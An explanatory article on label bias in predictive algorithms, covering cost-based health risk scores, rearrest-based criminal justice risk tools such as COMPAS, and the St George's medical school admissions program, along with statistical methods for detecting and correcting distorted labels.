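The audit also shows where the commercial score went wrong. When converted into a predicted number of conditions, the score was right on average, predicting 1.35 against an actual 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few for a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too many for everyone else. That group contained 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Part of the racial gap therefore arose because the score underestimated the sickest people of both races. The rest was a gap between Black and White patients within the audit's five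 groups of similar patients. Modenesi and colleagues detected this gap in three of the groups, and it was largest in the underestimated group, at 0.61 of a condition.

### Is cost a legitimate aim?

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth in October 2019, asking it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. According to Government Technology, the company replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, and it is a partial defence if the programme's purpose is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice, because saving money is one of the programme's aims and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings.

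Total cost is a poor label even for saving money. Much of an expensive patient's cost is unavoidable, such as planned surgery, and a nurse's phone calls won't reduce it. The evidence Obermeyer and colleagues review suggests that these programmes work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore prefer avoidable cost as the label. In the experiment, the model trained on avoidable cost captured more of it than the total-cost model, 21.5% against 18.7%, and also put more Black patients in its top group. So a good part of the disparity came from a label that wasn't particularly good for either saving money or identifying health need.

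Avoidable cost is also a flawed label, because people who can't easily see a doctor may end up in the emergency room for problems that others get treated earlier. None of the three labels measures how much each patient would gain from the programme, which is what the hospital most wants to know. Someone with seven serious conditions may gain less from a nurse's help than someone with three whose diabetes is starting to get out of control. The label experiment shows who would get a place under each rule, but not whose health would improve. Coots and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge an algorithm by its consequences for patients rather than by a statistical summary of its predictions. For this programme, that would mean comparing similar patients inside and outside it.

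### A biased model or a wrong target?

Researchers agree on the basic facts of the case but disagree about what to call it. Coots and colleagues classify it as label bias, and think developers can prevent such bias, at least in some circumstances, by choosing the target carefully. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) say the decisive problem was a mismatch between the target and its proxy, not "model bias in the conventional sense". They argue that cost would have passed an ordinary test of construct validity as a reliable measure of how much care people use, and that reviewers should also ask whether use is the ethically right thing to measure.

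Their description of the fault is accurate. The model did what its developers trained it to do, and adjusting its cost predictions for fairness would have left it still predicting cost. Their criticism of construct validity is less convincing. If the construct is need, a validity test must check whether cost tracks need equally well in both groups, and cost does not. Cost passes only if the tester has already accepted use of care as the construct. Jacobs and Wallach's version of validity, which includes the consequences of using a measure, would have revealed this problem.

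The choice of name matters somewhat in practice because it affects where people look for the fault. A team looking for a biased model will test its error rates and perhaps retrain it on a more balanced sample, but neither step would have changed anything here. If the team suspected the target instead, it would start by asking what the spending column leaves out.

### Detecting a distorted label early

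The original study needed tens of thousands of records and a product already in use. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a method that works on a small sample before anyone builds the final model. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. AEquity trains the network on larger and larger samples from each group and tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls. It uses the shape of this learning curve to calculate AEq, the base-2 logarithm of an estimated sample size. A higher AEq means the group's records are harder to learn.

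To compare candidate labels, the developer uses each one to sort patients into high and low risk, then calculates AEq separately for Black and White patients. If "high risk" means the same thing in both groups, high-risk Black patients should resemble high-risk White patients, and the two AEq values should be close. The developer picks the label with the smallest difference between the two values.

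Gulamali and colleagues tried this on 1,024 patients, half of them Black, with the same three labels as the Obermeyer experiment. Among high-risk patients, total cost gave a difference of 0.47, meaning one estimated sample size was about 1.4 times the other. Avoidable cost also gave a significant difference. The difference for chronic conditions was not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, differences remained under all three labels, though the smallest was for chronic conditions.

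AEquity needed only about a thousand records to pick out the better label, which is impressive, but this was a test on a case whose answer was already known. The method also assumes that people in equal need have equally varied medical records, whatever their group, which is much like assuming "we're all equal". If a disease really takes different forms in two groups, even a perfect label could produce a difference in AEq, and a label that missed the same share of illness in every Black patient might produce none. AEquity can also choose only among the labels it is given. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that when every available label is distorted, someone has to create a better one, which takes expertise and money.

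*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a statistical test for a finished model. The developer names one outcome the model should predict and one it should not, and the test checks whether the model predicts the first better. Coston ran the test on admissions and criminal justice data, not health records. A hospital could use it by naming serious illness as the outcome the model should predict and high spending as the one it should not, but it would still need a trustworthy record of serious illness.

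### Current practice

When Obermeyer and colleagues published their study, the industry normally judged algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The study cites a 2016 Society of Actuaries evaluation that compared the ten most widely used algorithms in this way. Some developers have since used other labels. The care management model at UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, predicts whether a patient will need a hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how its staff compared predicted with actual visits by race and ethnicity, gender and location. This check is sensible, but it treats hospital and emergency visits as the right measure of need.

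Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its own commercial diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and reported no indication of racial bias under the definition it had chosen.

*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises the broadest recent evidence, a survey of 93 American health insurers by 16 state regulators. Of these insurers, 86 were using, planning to use or exploring AI or machine learning. When asked whether they test the outcomes of their algorithms for bias, 63 said yes and 21 said no. Many of the tests they named, such as comparing error rates or predictive values between groups, treat the recorded outcome as correct. An insurer could run all of those tests on a model that predicts cost without asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. Humphreys does not report which labels the insurers'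 models learn from, so the analysis does not show how many insurers still use spending as a measure of need.

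## Arrest as a label for crime

Crime researchers have no equivalent of the diagnoses and blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues could compare with hospital spending, because most offences leave no official record unless the police hear about them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey estimating that only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019 were reported to the police. Drug offences usually have no victim to report them.

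American courts use risk assessment tools to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, how to sentence them and whether to grant parole. The judge wants to know whether someone will commit another crime, but the tools usually predict whether the person will miss a court date or the police will arrest them again within a set period, as Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*. Developers train the tools on rearrest because they have records of it.

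Suppose that 10% of the people released in each of two areas go on to reoffend. Police in the first area arrest 60% of those who reoffend, and police in the second arrest 30%. If nobody is arrested by mistake, a model that knows the area learns

risk = P(reoffend) × P(arrest, given a new offence),

which is 6% in the first area and 3% in the second. A court that detained everyone with a risk above 5% would detain everybody from the first area and nobody from the second, though both groups are equally likely to reoffend. Checking the model against the next year's arrests would confirm that it was right.

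### The same record, different behaviour

Developers often give a model every feature they have, assuming it will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that doing so can backfire when the label is a proxy.

If two people, one from each area, have three past arrests each, those arrests correspond to about five offences in the first area and about ten in the second. The person from the second area has probably offended more and, if past offending predicts future offending, is more likely to offend again. But a model trained on rearrest gives the higher score to the person from the first area, because the police there make more arrests per offence. Among people with the same arrest record, heavier policing is therefore associated with more future arrests but fewer future offences.

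In the preprint of the paper, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) write this as a set of equations. Z is the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are the person's criminal behaviour in two periods, and A₀ and A₁ are arrests in those periods:

B₀ = βZ + noise, B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

Here α is the effect of policing on arrests for a given level of behaviour, β links neighbourhood to behaviour, and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. The noise terms for behaviour in the two periods have a covariance of δ, so someone who offends more than their neighbours in one period tends to do so in the next. All five variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

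The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β. If β is zero, so that neighbourhood has no bearing on behaviour, the equations give these as the best predictions from past arrests and neighbourhood:

future arrests ≈ 0.08A₀ + 0.37Z

future behaviour ≈ 0.19A₀ − 0.08Z

A model trained on arrests learns the first line. It adds 0.37 for each standard deviation of extra policing, when a prediction of behaviour should subtract 0.08. The mean squared errors work out as follows:

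| Model trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| The average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding neighbourhood makes the model clearly better at predicting arrests, but it then predicts behaviour worse than a model that gives everybody the same score.

### When to leave a feature out

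The general result needs no assumptions about policing. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the features that a developer might add. The simple model is Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X] and the complex one is Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]. Theorem 1 gives the difference between their errors on the true outcome:

E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)].

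The first two terms on the right measure how much Z improves prediction of the proxy, and together they are never negative. They count against the complex model here because they also measure how far Z moves its predictions. The complex model does better only if the last term is large enough to offset them, which requires that, among people with the same X, those with higher predictions really do have higher outcomes. If the covariance in that term is zero or negative on average, the simple model does better whenever the two models differ.

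Corollary 1 turns this into a rule for a single feature Z that enters the complex model linearly, as f(X) + cZ. The developer should omit Z if, given X, its average covariance with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign to its average covariance with the proxy. The developer can calculate the covariance with the proxy from the data but has to assume the sign of the covariance with the true outcome.

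The corollary's condition is stricter than necessary. In the linear case, the theorem implies that when Z has a positive covariance with the proxy, omitting Z helps whenever its covariance with the true outcome is less than half that value. With the settings above, the two covariances have opposite signs only while β is below about 0.09, but the simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38. So leaving out neighbourhood can improve predictions of behaviour even when neighbourhood has a real, moderate relationship with crime.

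None of this applies if the proxy is just the true outcome plus independent noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that in that case adding information does not increase the expected error, which is consistent with the usual advice to add more.

### Two tests of the rule

The researchers first tried the rule on 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained a simple model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and a complex one that also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They had no record of who really reoffended, so they simulated it. Each person reoffended with probability

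logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ),

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, this gives a 43% chance of reoffending outside those districts. If ρ is −0.5, the chance inside them is 31%.

The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation makes the disputed assumption explicit, but it can't show which case applies to the county. ρ is also easy to misread. It compares people of the same age with the same number of arrests, so it can be negative even if living in a heavily policed district has no effect on crime.

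The second test used the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which record both spending and illness. Both models predicted future cost. The complex model used 150 predictors, and the simple one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic variables. The researchers then counted the patients selected by each model who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The simple model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size they tried.

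This is better evidence than the first test, since nobody had to invent the outcome. It is encouraging for organisations that can't change their label, because here they could do better just by deleting columns. However, a recorded diagnosis is an imperfect measure of need, and the test doesn't show which of the 22 deleted predictors were harmful.

### How closely arrests follow offences

In arrest data, whether a feature correlates positively or negatively with crime depends on whom the police catch, which varies a lot by offence. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs. Black people were nonetheless more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

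Many researchers trust arrests for violence more than other arrests, because the police have less discretion over them. Beck and Blumstein (2018) found that victims' reports of offenders' race were close to the recorded race of the people arrested, and took this as support for using arrest to indicate involvement in violent crime. Several evaluations of risk tools have concentrated on violent rearrest for similar reasons.

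Fogliato and colleagues checked this against almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often an arrest followed.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
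| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |

The gap is in the opposite direction to the one for drugs, and much of it comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black, while in the Nashville area the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each area the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but pooling the two produces a 15-point gap.

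The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They can't separate these explanations with their data, and differences in how departments record crime may also contribute.

In a regression that controlled for the circumstances of each incident, White offenders had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery and 3 to 4% higher odds for assault. The differences for rape and murder were not statistically significant. These estimates are shaky, because reweighting the sample changed the size of the race coefficient and sometimes its sign. For rape and simple assault with Black victims, for instance, White offenders seemed less likely to be arrested. The records also leave out crimes the police never heard about, and they count most Hispanic people as White.

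Beck and Blumstein's conclusion is reasonable, at least roughly, as an account of which groups commit violent crime. In the 16 states, Black people were 41% of offenders, and the arrest rates imply they were about 34% of those arrested. But a risk tool scores individuals, and similar group shares don't mean that each offender is equally likely to be arrested. A tool trained on these records could rate someone who commits assaults in Nashville as about twice as risky as someone who does the same in Memphis. It would also understate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of recorded rapes led to an arrest.

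Zilka and colleagues estimated what all this does to four tools that courts and other agencies use. They took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and matched Black and White people by sex, age band and number of arrests for each type of offence. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher, as a share of each tool's range. The researchers then estimated how many offences the police had missed in each demographic group, using

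offences = arrests / arrest rate,

with arrest rates from national surveys of drug use and crime victims. They distributed the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests. When they matched people on this partly simulated record of offences, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 10.7 points.

Black people got higher scores than White people with the same estimated offending, even though the police records showed that White offenders were more likely to be arrested for assault and robbery. Drug and drink-driving offences are a likely reason, since they are numerous and the surveys showed higher arrest rates for them among Black men. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one county, and their main estimate assigned all of a group's missing offences to people who already had an arrest record. When they estimated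 that share from data instead, the gap was slightly smaller. The comparison between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White people showed no similar increase, but the victim survey had too few Hispanic cases to give reliable arrest rates.

### How much bias would overturn a finding

Researchers who cannot measure the bias in a label can still ask how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this in 2020 for COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. Critics replied that the score was calibrated across the two groups. ProPublica and its critics both judged the score against rearrest.

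The analysis introduces "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being arrested. Its simplest version assumes no false arrests and that the police catch every Black reoffender. A single number, α, is then the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists. The researchers call these assumptions implausible but use them to keep the algebra short. A supplement extends the results to bias in both groups.

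Among white defendants, COMPAS flagged 23% of those without a rearrest as high-risk and missed 48% of those with one. Take 1,000 white defendants and suppose, for round numbers, that 400 had a rearrest. COMPAS then wrongly flagged 138 of the other 600 and missed 192 of the 400. Now suppose α is 0.12, so that 120 of the 600 had in fact reoffended. The true error rates depend on how COMPAS had scored those 120 people:

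| Scores of the 120 hidden recidivists | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| All low-risk | 138/480 = 29% | 312/520 = 60% |
| All high-risk | 18/480 = 4% | 192/520 = 37% |

Every other arrangement falls between these limits. The researchers chose 0.12 because it makes white defendants' reoffending rate equal to Black defendants' rearrest rate. Some people had dismissed ProPublica's finding as a by-product of different rearrest rates, which would suggest that the disparities should vanish if the true rates were equal.

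The gaps in false positive and false negative rates can't both narrow. That would require the white false positive rate to rise, which happens only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists as high-risk, and the white false negative rate to fall, which happens only if it flagged more than 52% of them. For most arrangements, the disparities are larger than ProPublica reported.

The critics' finding is fragile too. With α at 0.04, COMPAS could fail the calibration test under some arrangements of the hidden recidivists, and at 0.07 it might fail under all of them. In a second version of the test, 20 hidden recidivists were enough for COMPAS to fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. That arrangement is artificial, but the number rose only to 30 when the researchers required the hidden cases to be more spread out.

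Bias in the label can also make a fair tool look unfair. Judged by rearrests, a tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, or 6.9% of white reoffenders. In that case, a court that lowered white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rate might make the tool less fair.

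These calculations avoid guessing which people the police missed, but the resulting bounds are very wide. The AUC of COMPAS for white defendants is about 0.69 against rearrest, but with α at 0.12, its AUC against actual reoffending could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84. Someone also has to decide which values of α are believable. The examples assume that more white reoffenders than Black reoffenders escape arrest. That fits the evidence on drugs, but the opposite is true of the assaults and robberies in the 16 states.

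*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) re-ran the analysis with a general computational method that makes it easier to try other assumptions, and its results always matched the original bounds. The paper warns that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic assumptions can give false reassurance.

### Correcting the label

An analyst who knew the arrest rates could undo the distortion. In the two-area example, dividing 6% by 0.6 and 3% by 0.3 recovers the true risk of 10% in both places. But if the analyst believed the arrest rates were 50% and 40%, the corrected risks would be 12% and 7.5%, and the first area would still look more dangerous.

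*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) develops a more flexible correction. The model treats each person's behaviour as unknown and estimates it together with the process that turns behaviour into arrests. The analyst supplies prior distributions, which specify how plausible different values of α, β, γ and the other parameters are before the data are considered. The output is a range of predictions that reflects any uncertainty in those priors.

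They tested the Bayesian model on the simulated world of behaviour, neighbourhood and arrest that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had built. Leaving neighbourhood out of an ordinary model helped in this simulation, but past arrests still partly reflected policing. With β at zero, the complex model, which included neighbourhood, overpredicted behaviour by 0.40 for each standard deviation of extra policing, and the simple model, which left it out, overpredicted behaviour by 0.09. The Bayesian model's errors were not correlated with neighbourhood. It also predicted behaviour more accurately than both ordinary models at every value of β, and about as well as a model trained on behaviour itself.

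That result depended largely on information the researchers gave the model. Arrest data can't determine β or γ, so they centred the priors for both on the true values, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and assumed they knew how much behaviour varied. When they deliberately used wrong values for β or γ, accuracy fell, and a wrong β brought back the bias by neighbourhood. They accept that such knowledge isn't available for real crime, calling criminal behaviour "virtually impossible to quantify".

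The method looks much more useful for diabetes, Mikhaeil and colleagues' other example. Earlier research estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured Americans with diabetes. They used these figures to correct a model trained on diagnoses, then checked it against blood tests. Its predictions closely matched the true rates for both insured and uninsured people. Correcting arrest data would require equally good estimates of how many offences in each area or group do not lead to arrest. If the groups are racial, the correction may also break laws against treating people differently by race.

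### What else the score predicts

Coston's discriminant validity test, which came up in the health case, doesn't try to recover the true outcome. For a court's risk score, the permissible outcome might be rearrest and the impermissible one being young. The test has four steps:

1. Convert the score into a probability of each outcome separately, using data set aside for the purpose.
2. For every person, calculate the prediction error on each outcome.
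3. Subtract the error on the permissible outcome from the error on the impermissible one.
4. Test whether the differences are reliably above zero.

The starting assumption is that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well, and the developer needs strong evidence to reject it. Failing to reject it is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small.

Coston applied the test to COMPAS, with rearrest within two years as the permissible outcome and being under 25 and being Black as the impermissible ones. COMPAS didn't pass for either impermissible outcome. The p-value was about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, and the threshold was 0.025 after adjusting for running two tests. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race.

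The result for age is weaker evidence than it looks, because rarer outcomes are easier to predict with a small average error. Suppose 20% of defendants are under 25 and 45% are rearrested. A score with no information about either would, after the first step, predict 20% and 45% for everyone. Its mean squared error would be 0.16 for age and about 0.25 for rearrest, so it would seem to predict age better. Coston's conversion step is meant to remove the influence of base rates, but it doesn't remove this effect. The comparison with race is fairer, because in these data both race and rearrest split defendants roughly in half.

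The test also has to assume that rearrest reflects offending better than the impermissible outcome does. Coston stresses that a score could pass while predicting a poor proxy for crime, and that the COMPAS data cover only defendants who had the chance to reoffend, not those kept in jail. The result also depends heavily on which impermissible outcome the developer thinks to name. The scores of 6% and 3% in the two-area example could pass a test against age but would fail one against area, because they reveal which area each person lives in.

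## St George's medical school: past selectors' decisions as labels

When an organisation builds a program to imitate its own past selections, each label is only somebody's opinion of an applicant, whereas a label based on an arrest at least records something the police did. By 1982 such a program was screening every applicant to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated breaches of Britain's race relations law, found the school guilty of discriminating by race and sex.

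### Copying the panel

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, wanted staff to spend less time reading application forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he also hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently. He studied how he and his colleagues made their choices, wrote rules that imitated them, and kept adjusting the rules. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) reported in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that by 1979 the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Franglen adjusted the rules himself, so this wasn't machine learning in the modern sense, but the panel's gradings served as labels in much the same way.

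The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could carry a penalty of 15 points, and being a woman carried an average penalty of three. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking him to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the program would have invited the man to interview and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties, although IEEE Spectrum describes them as points deducted rather than added.

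The school had roughly 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of them and made offers to about 70% of those, so most rejected applicants were turned down at the stage the program handled. According to Lowry and Macpherson, up to 60 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the commission. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school had accepted that the allegations were true and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had previously rejected.

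### What 90–95% agreement proves

The school's administrators took Franglen's figure as proof that the program could replace the assessors, while Lowry and Macpherson took it as proof that the program was "merely reflecting" a bias the assessors already had. The numbers don't quite support the further claim that the high agreement was itself the fault.

Suppose the panel rejected 60 of the 2,000 applicants because of their race or sex and interviewed 60 others in their place. A fair program that otherwise copied the panel perfectly would disagree with it about those 120 people and agree about the other 1,880, or 94%. If the 90–95% was a rate of agreement, as IEEE Spectrum describes it, a fair program could have scored as well as the one the school used, so the figure couldn't show whether the program discriminated.

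Agreement with the panel did more harm as a target. Franglen adjusted the rules to match the panel's decisions more closely. By that standard, a penalty for foreign names was an improvement, because it would make the program agree with the panel on more of those 120 cases. Any change that made the program fairer than the panel would have looked like an error.

Other checks failed too. An internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the committee that the rules came from past admissions data and had only a marginal effect. The student body also looked reassuring, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But nobody knew what share of applicants had such names, so neither figure showed whether selection was fair. Collier's test worked because the program could score the same form twice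 with two fields changed, whereas human assessors would have remembered the first reading.

### Why later results can't replace the verdicts

The school could have tried to train a program on the outcomes the panel was supposed to predict, such as whether a student passes the course or becomes a good doctor. But it would know those outcomes only for the people it admitted. With 150 places for 2,000 applicants, more than nine in ten applicants would have no label. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

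The rejected applicants, whose course results are missing, are not a random sample, which is a worse problem than having too little data. Suppose 100 applicants have weak school grades and half of them would pass the course. The interviewers admit the ten who impress them most, and nine of those pass. A model trained only on the grades and results of admitted students will estimate that 90% of applicants with weak grades would pass, when the true figure is 50%.

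A penalty against one group distorts the file further. If applicants with foreign names need better qualifications to get in, the file will contain no results for capable people who narrowly miss that higher standard, the people the school most needs to learn about. The school could admit some applicants at random to see how such people perform, but few medical schools would want to.

### Reweighting the panel's decisions

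A developer who has only the panel's verdicts can try to correct them. Some methods change labels, for example by turning some rejections into acceptances. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that the law may treat this as training on falsified data. They instead leave every label unchanged and weight some examples more heavily than others.

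In their model, an applicant with features x has a true probability y_true of deserving a positive label, but the labellers apply a different probability, y_bias. They are trying to be accurate while favouring one group. The assumption is that y_bias is as close to y_true as it can be while showing a certain amount of bias, ε:

minimise E[D(ŷ ‖ y_true)] subject to E[Σ ŷ(y|x) c(x, y)] = ε.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ ŷ log(ŷ / y_true), which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The function c expresses a definition of fairness, and the constrained average is zero when the labels are fair. If fairness means equal rates of positive labels, c(x, 0) is always 0, and c(x, 1) is 1/Z − 1 for members of the group and −1 for everyone else, where Z is the group's share of the applicants.

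To solve this, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint. For each x, the labellers' probabilities must then minimise

Σ ŷ(y|x) [log ŷ(y|x) − log y_true(y|x) + λc(x, y)]

while adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the bracket must have the same value for both labels, which gives

y_bias(y|x) ∝ y_true(y|x) · exp(−λc(x, y)),

and therefore

y_true(y|x) ∝ y_bias(y|x) · exp(λc(x, y)).

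The last exponential is the weight, scaled so that the weights for the two possible labels sum to 1. This means the labellers multiply the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. A fixed penalty of 15 points would have roughly this effect if the score behaved like the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose the panel cuts one group's odds of an interview to a third of what they should be and judges everyone else correctly. Applicants from that group with an even chance of deserving an interview then get one 25% of the time. The correction gives each of the group's acceptances a weight of ¾ and each rejection a weight of ¼. Among 100 of these applicants, the 25 acceptances and the 75 rejections each total 18.75 after weighting, which restores the even chance. Applicants from the group with an 80% chance of deserving an interview get one 57% of the time, and the same weights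 restore the 80%.

The developer doesn't know the factor, so the algorithm has to search for it. It first trains a model with equal weights and compares the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate. If the group's rate is lower, it raises λ and trains again, repeating this until the rates match. The developer therefore builds in equality between the groups. This is the "we're all equal" assumption from the admissions model, and it carries the same risk if the groups' true rates differ.

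Jiang and Nachum tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits after changing a random 20% of the training labels to "2". An ordinary model got 88.2% of the test digits right, the reweighted one 96.2%, and a model trained on the correct labels 97.9%. However, the researchers had set the method to predict "2" 10% of the time, which was the true rate.

They also tried it on census records, where the label is whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Requiring equal rates of positive predictions cut the measured unfairness from 0.117 to 0.004 but raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. Many of those extra errors were probably real, because the label was based on income rather than a selector's opinion. If the labels had been a biased panel's decisions, some of the extra errors might not have been real mistakes.

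### When a fairness rule finds the best model

The admissions example showed that treating groups as equal can make decisions more accurate when the data under-measure one of them. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) works out when a fairness constraint leads to the model most accurate for the true labels.

In their model, a share r of the population belongs to a disadvantaged group B and the rest to group A. The best possible classifier selects the same fraction of both groups and has the same error rate, η, in both, with its errors spread evenly. Group A's data are sound, but in group B each truly positive example stays in the data with probability β₊ and each truly negative one with probability β₋. The labellers then mark each remaining positive example as negative with probability ν.

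The developer looks for the model with the fewest apparent errors that also satisfies "equal opportunity", meaning that it selects the same share of recorded positives in each group. Blum and Stangl proved that this search finds the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

If the first condition fails, rejecting everybody produces fewer apparent errors, and if the second fails, accepting everybody does. However severe the bias, both conditions hold whenever group B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, as long as some examples of each kind survive and the labellers don't mark down every positive example.

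Suppose group B is a quarter of the applicants, η is 10%, no examples are missing, and the panel marks down 60% of the deserving applicants in group B. Of the group B applicants the best classifier would select, 90% deserve a place but only 36% have a positive label, so an ordinary model rejects the whole group. The two expressions come to 0.53 and 0.83, so the rule still finds the best classifier. This works because the panel marks down deserving applicants at random, so the best classifier still selects the same share of recorded positives in both groups. Under the rule, a model that rejected everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A too, which would produce many errors on the sound data.

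Small changes to the rule can stop it from working. "Equalised odds", which also requires equal false positive rates, fails once the labellers mark people down. When the best classifier selects a deserving applicant who has a negative label, that applicant is counted as a false positive.

Reweighting group B until its share of positive labels matches group A's works if examples are only missing or only mislabelled, but it can fail when both happen. Suppose group B has 1,200 applicants, of whom 300 deserve a positive label, the same proportion as in group A. If two-thirds of the other 900 are missing from the data and the labellers give half of the deserving applicants negative labels, the data contain 600 applicants, of whom 150 have positive labels. That is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of the deserving applicants have the wrong label.

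Blum and Stangl accept that groups may not have equal true rates in some settings. Their assumption that labellers' errors are random also fits St George's badly. A 15-point penalty changes the outcome only for applicants who would otherwise clear the interview cutoff by less than 15 points, so an outstanding applicant with a foreign name would still get an interview. The constant factor that Jiang and Nachum assume is probably closer to what the program did, but a panel's verdicts alone don't show which description is right.

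### Restricting what the model can see

The St George's score had separate entries for name and sex, so anyone who knew about them could have deleted them. A model that reads whole applications can pick up the same information from thousands of small cues. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, therefore restricted their model's inputs to what admissions officers consider relevant.

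The researchers had 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy from the 2025–26 cycle. Officers had scored each from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and then added a known bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by random amounts that averaged b points. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest average gap they added was 5 points.

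A common way to feed documents to a model is to convert them into embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The embeddings of these applications, about 1,000 numbers each, revealed gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. To measure the effect, the researchers had a language model rewrite each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. This is Collier's test applied to a whole file. They showed that, for a model trained on the biased scores,

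male–female gap = gap when trained on the true scores + 2b × (change in the estimated probability that the applicant is male).

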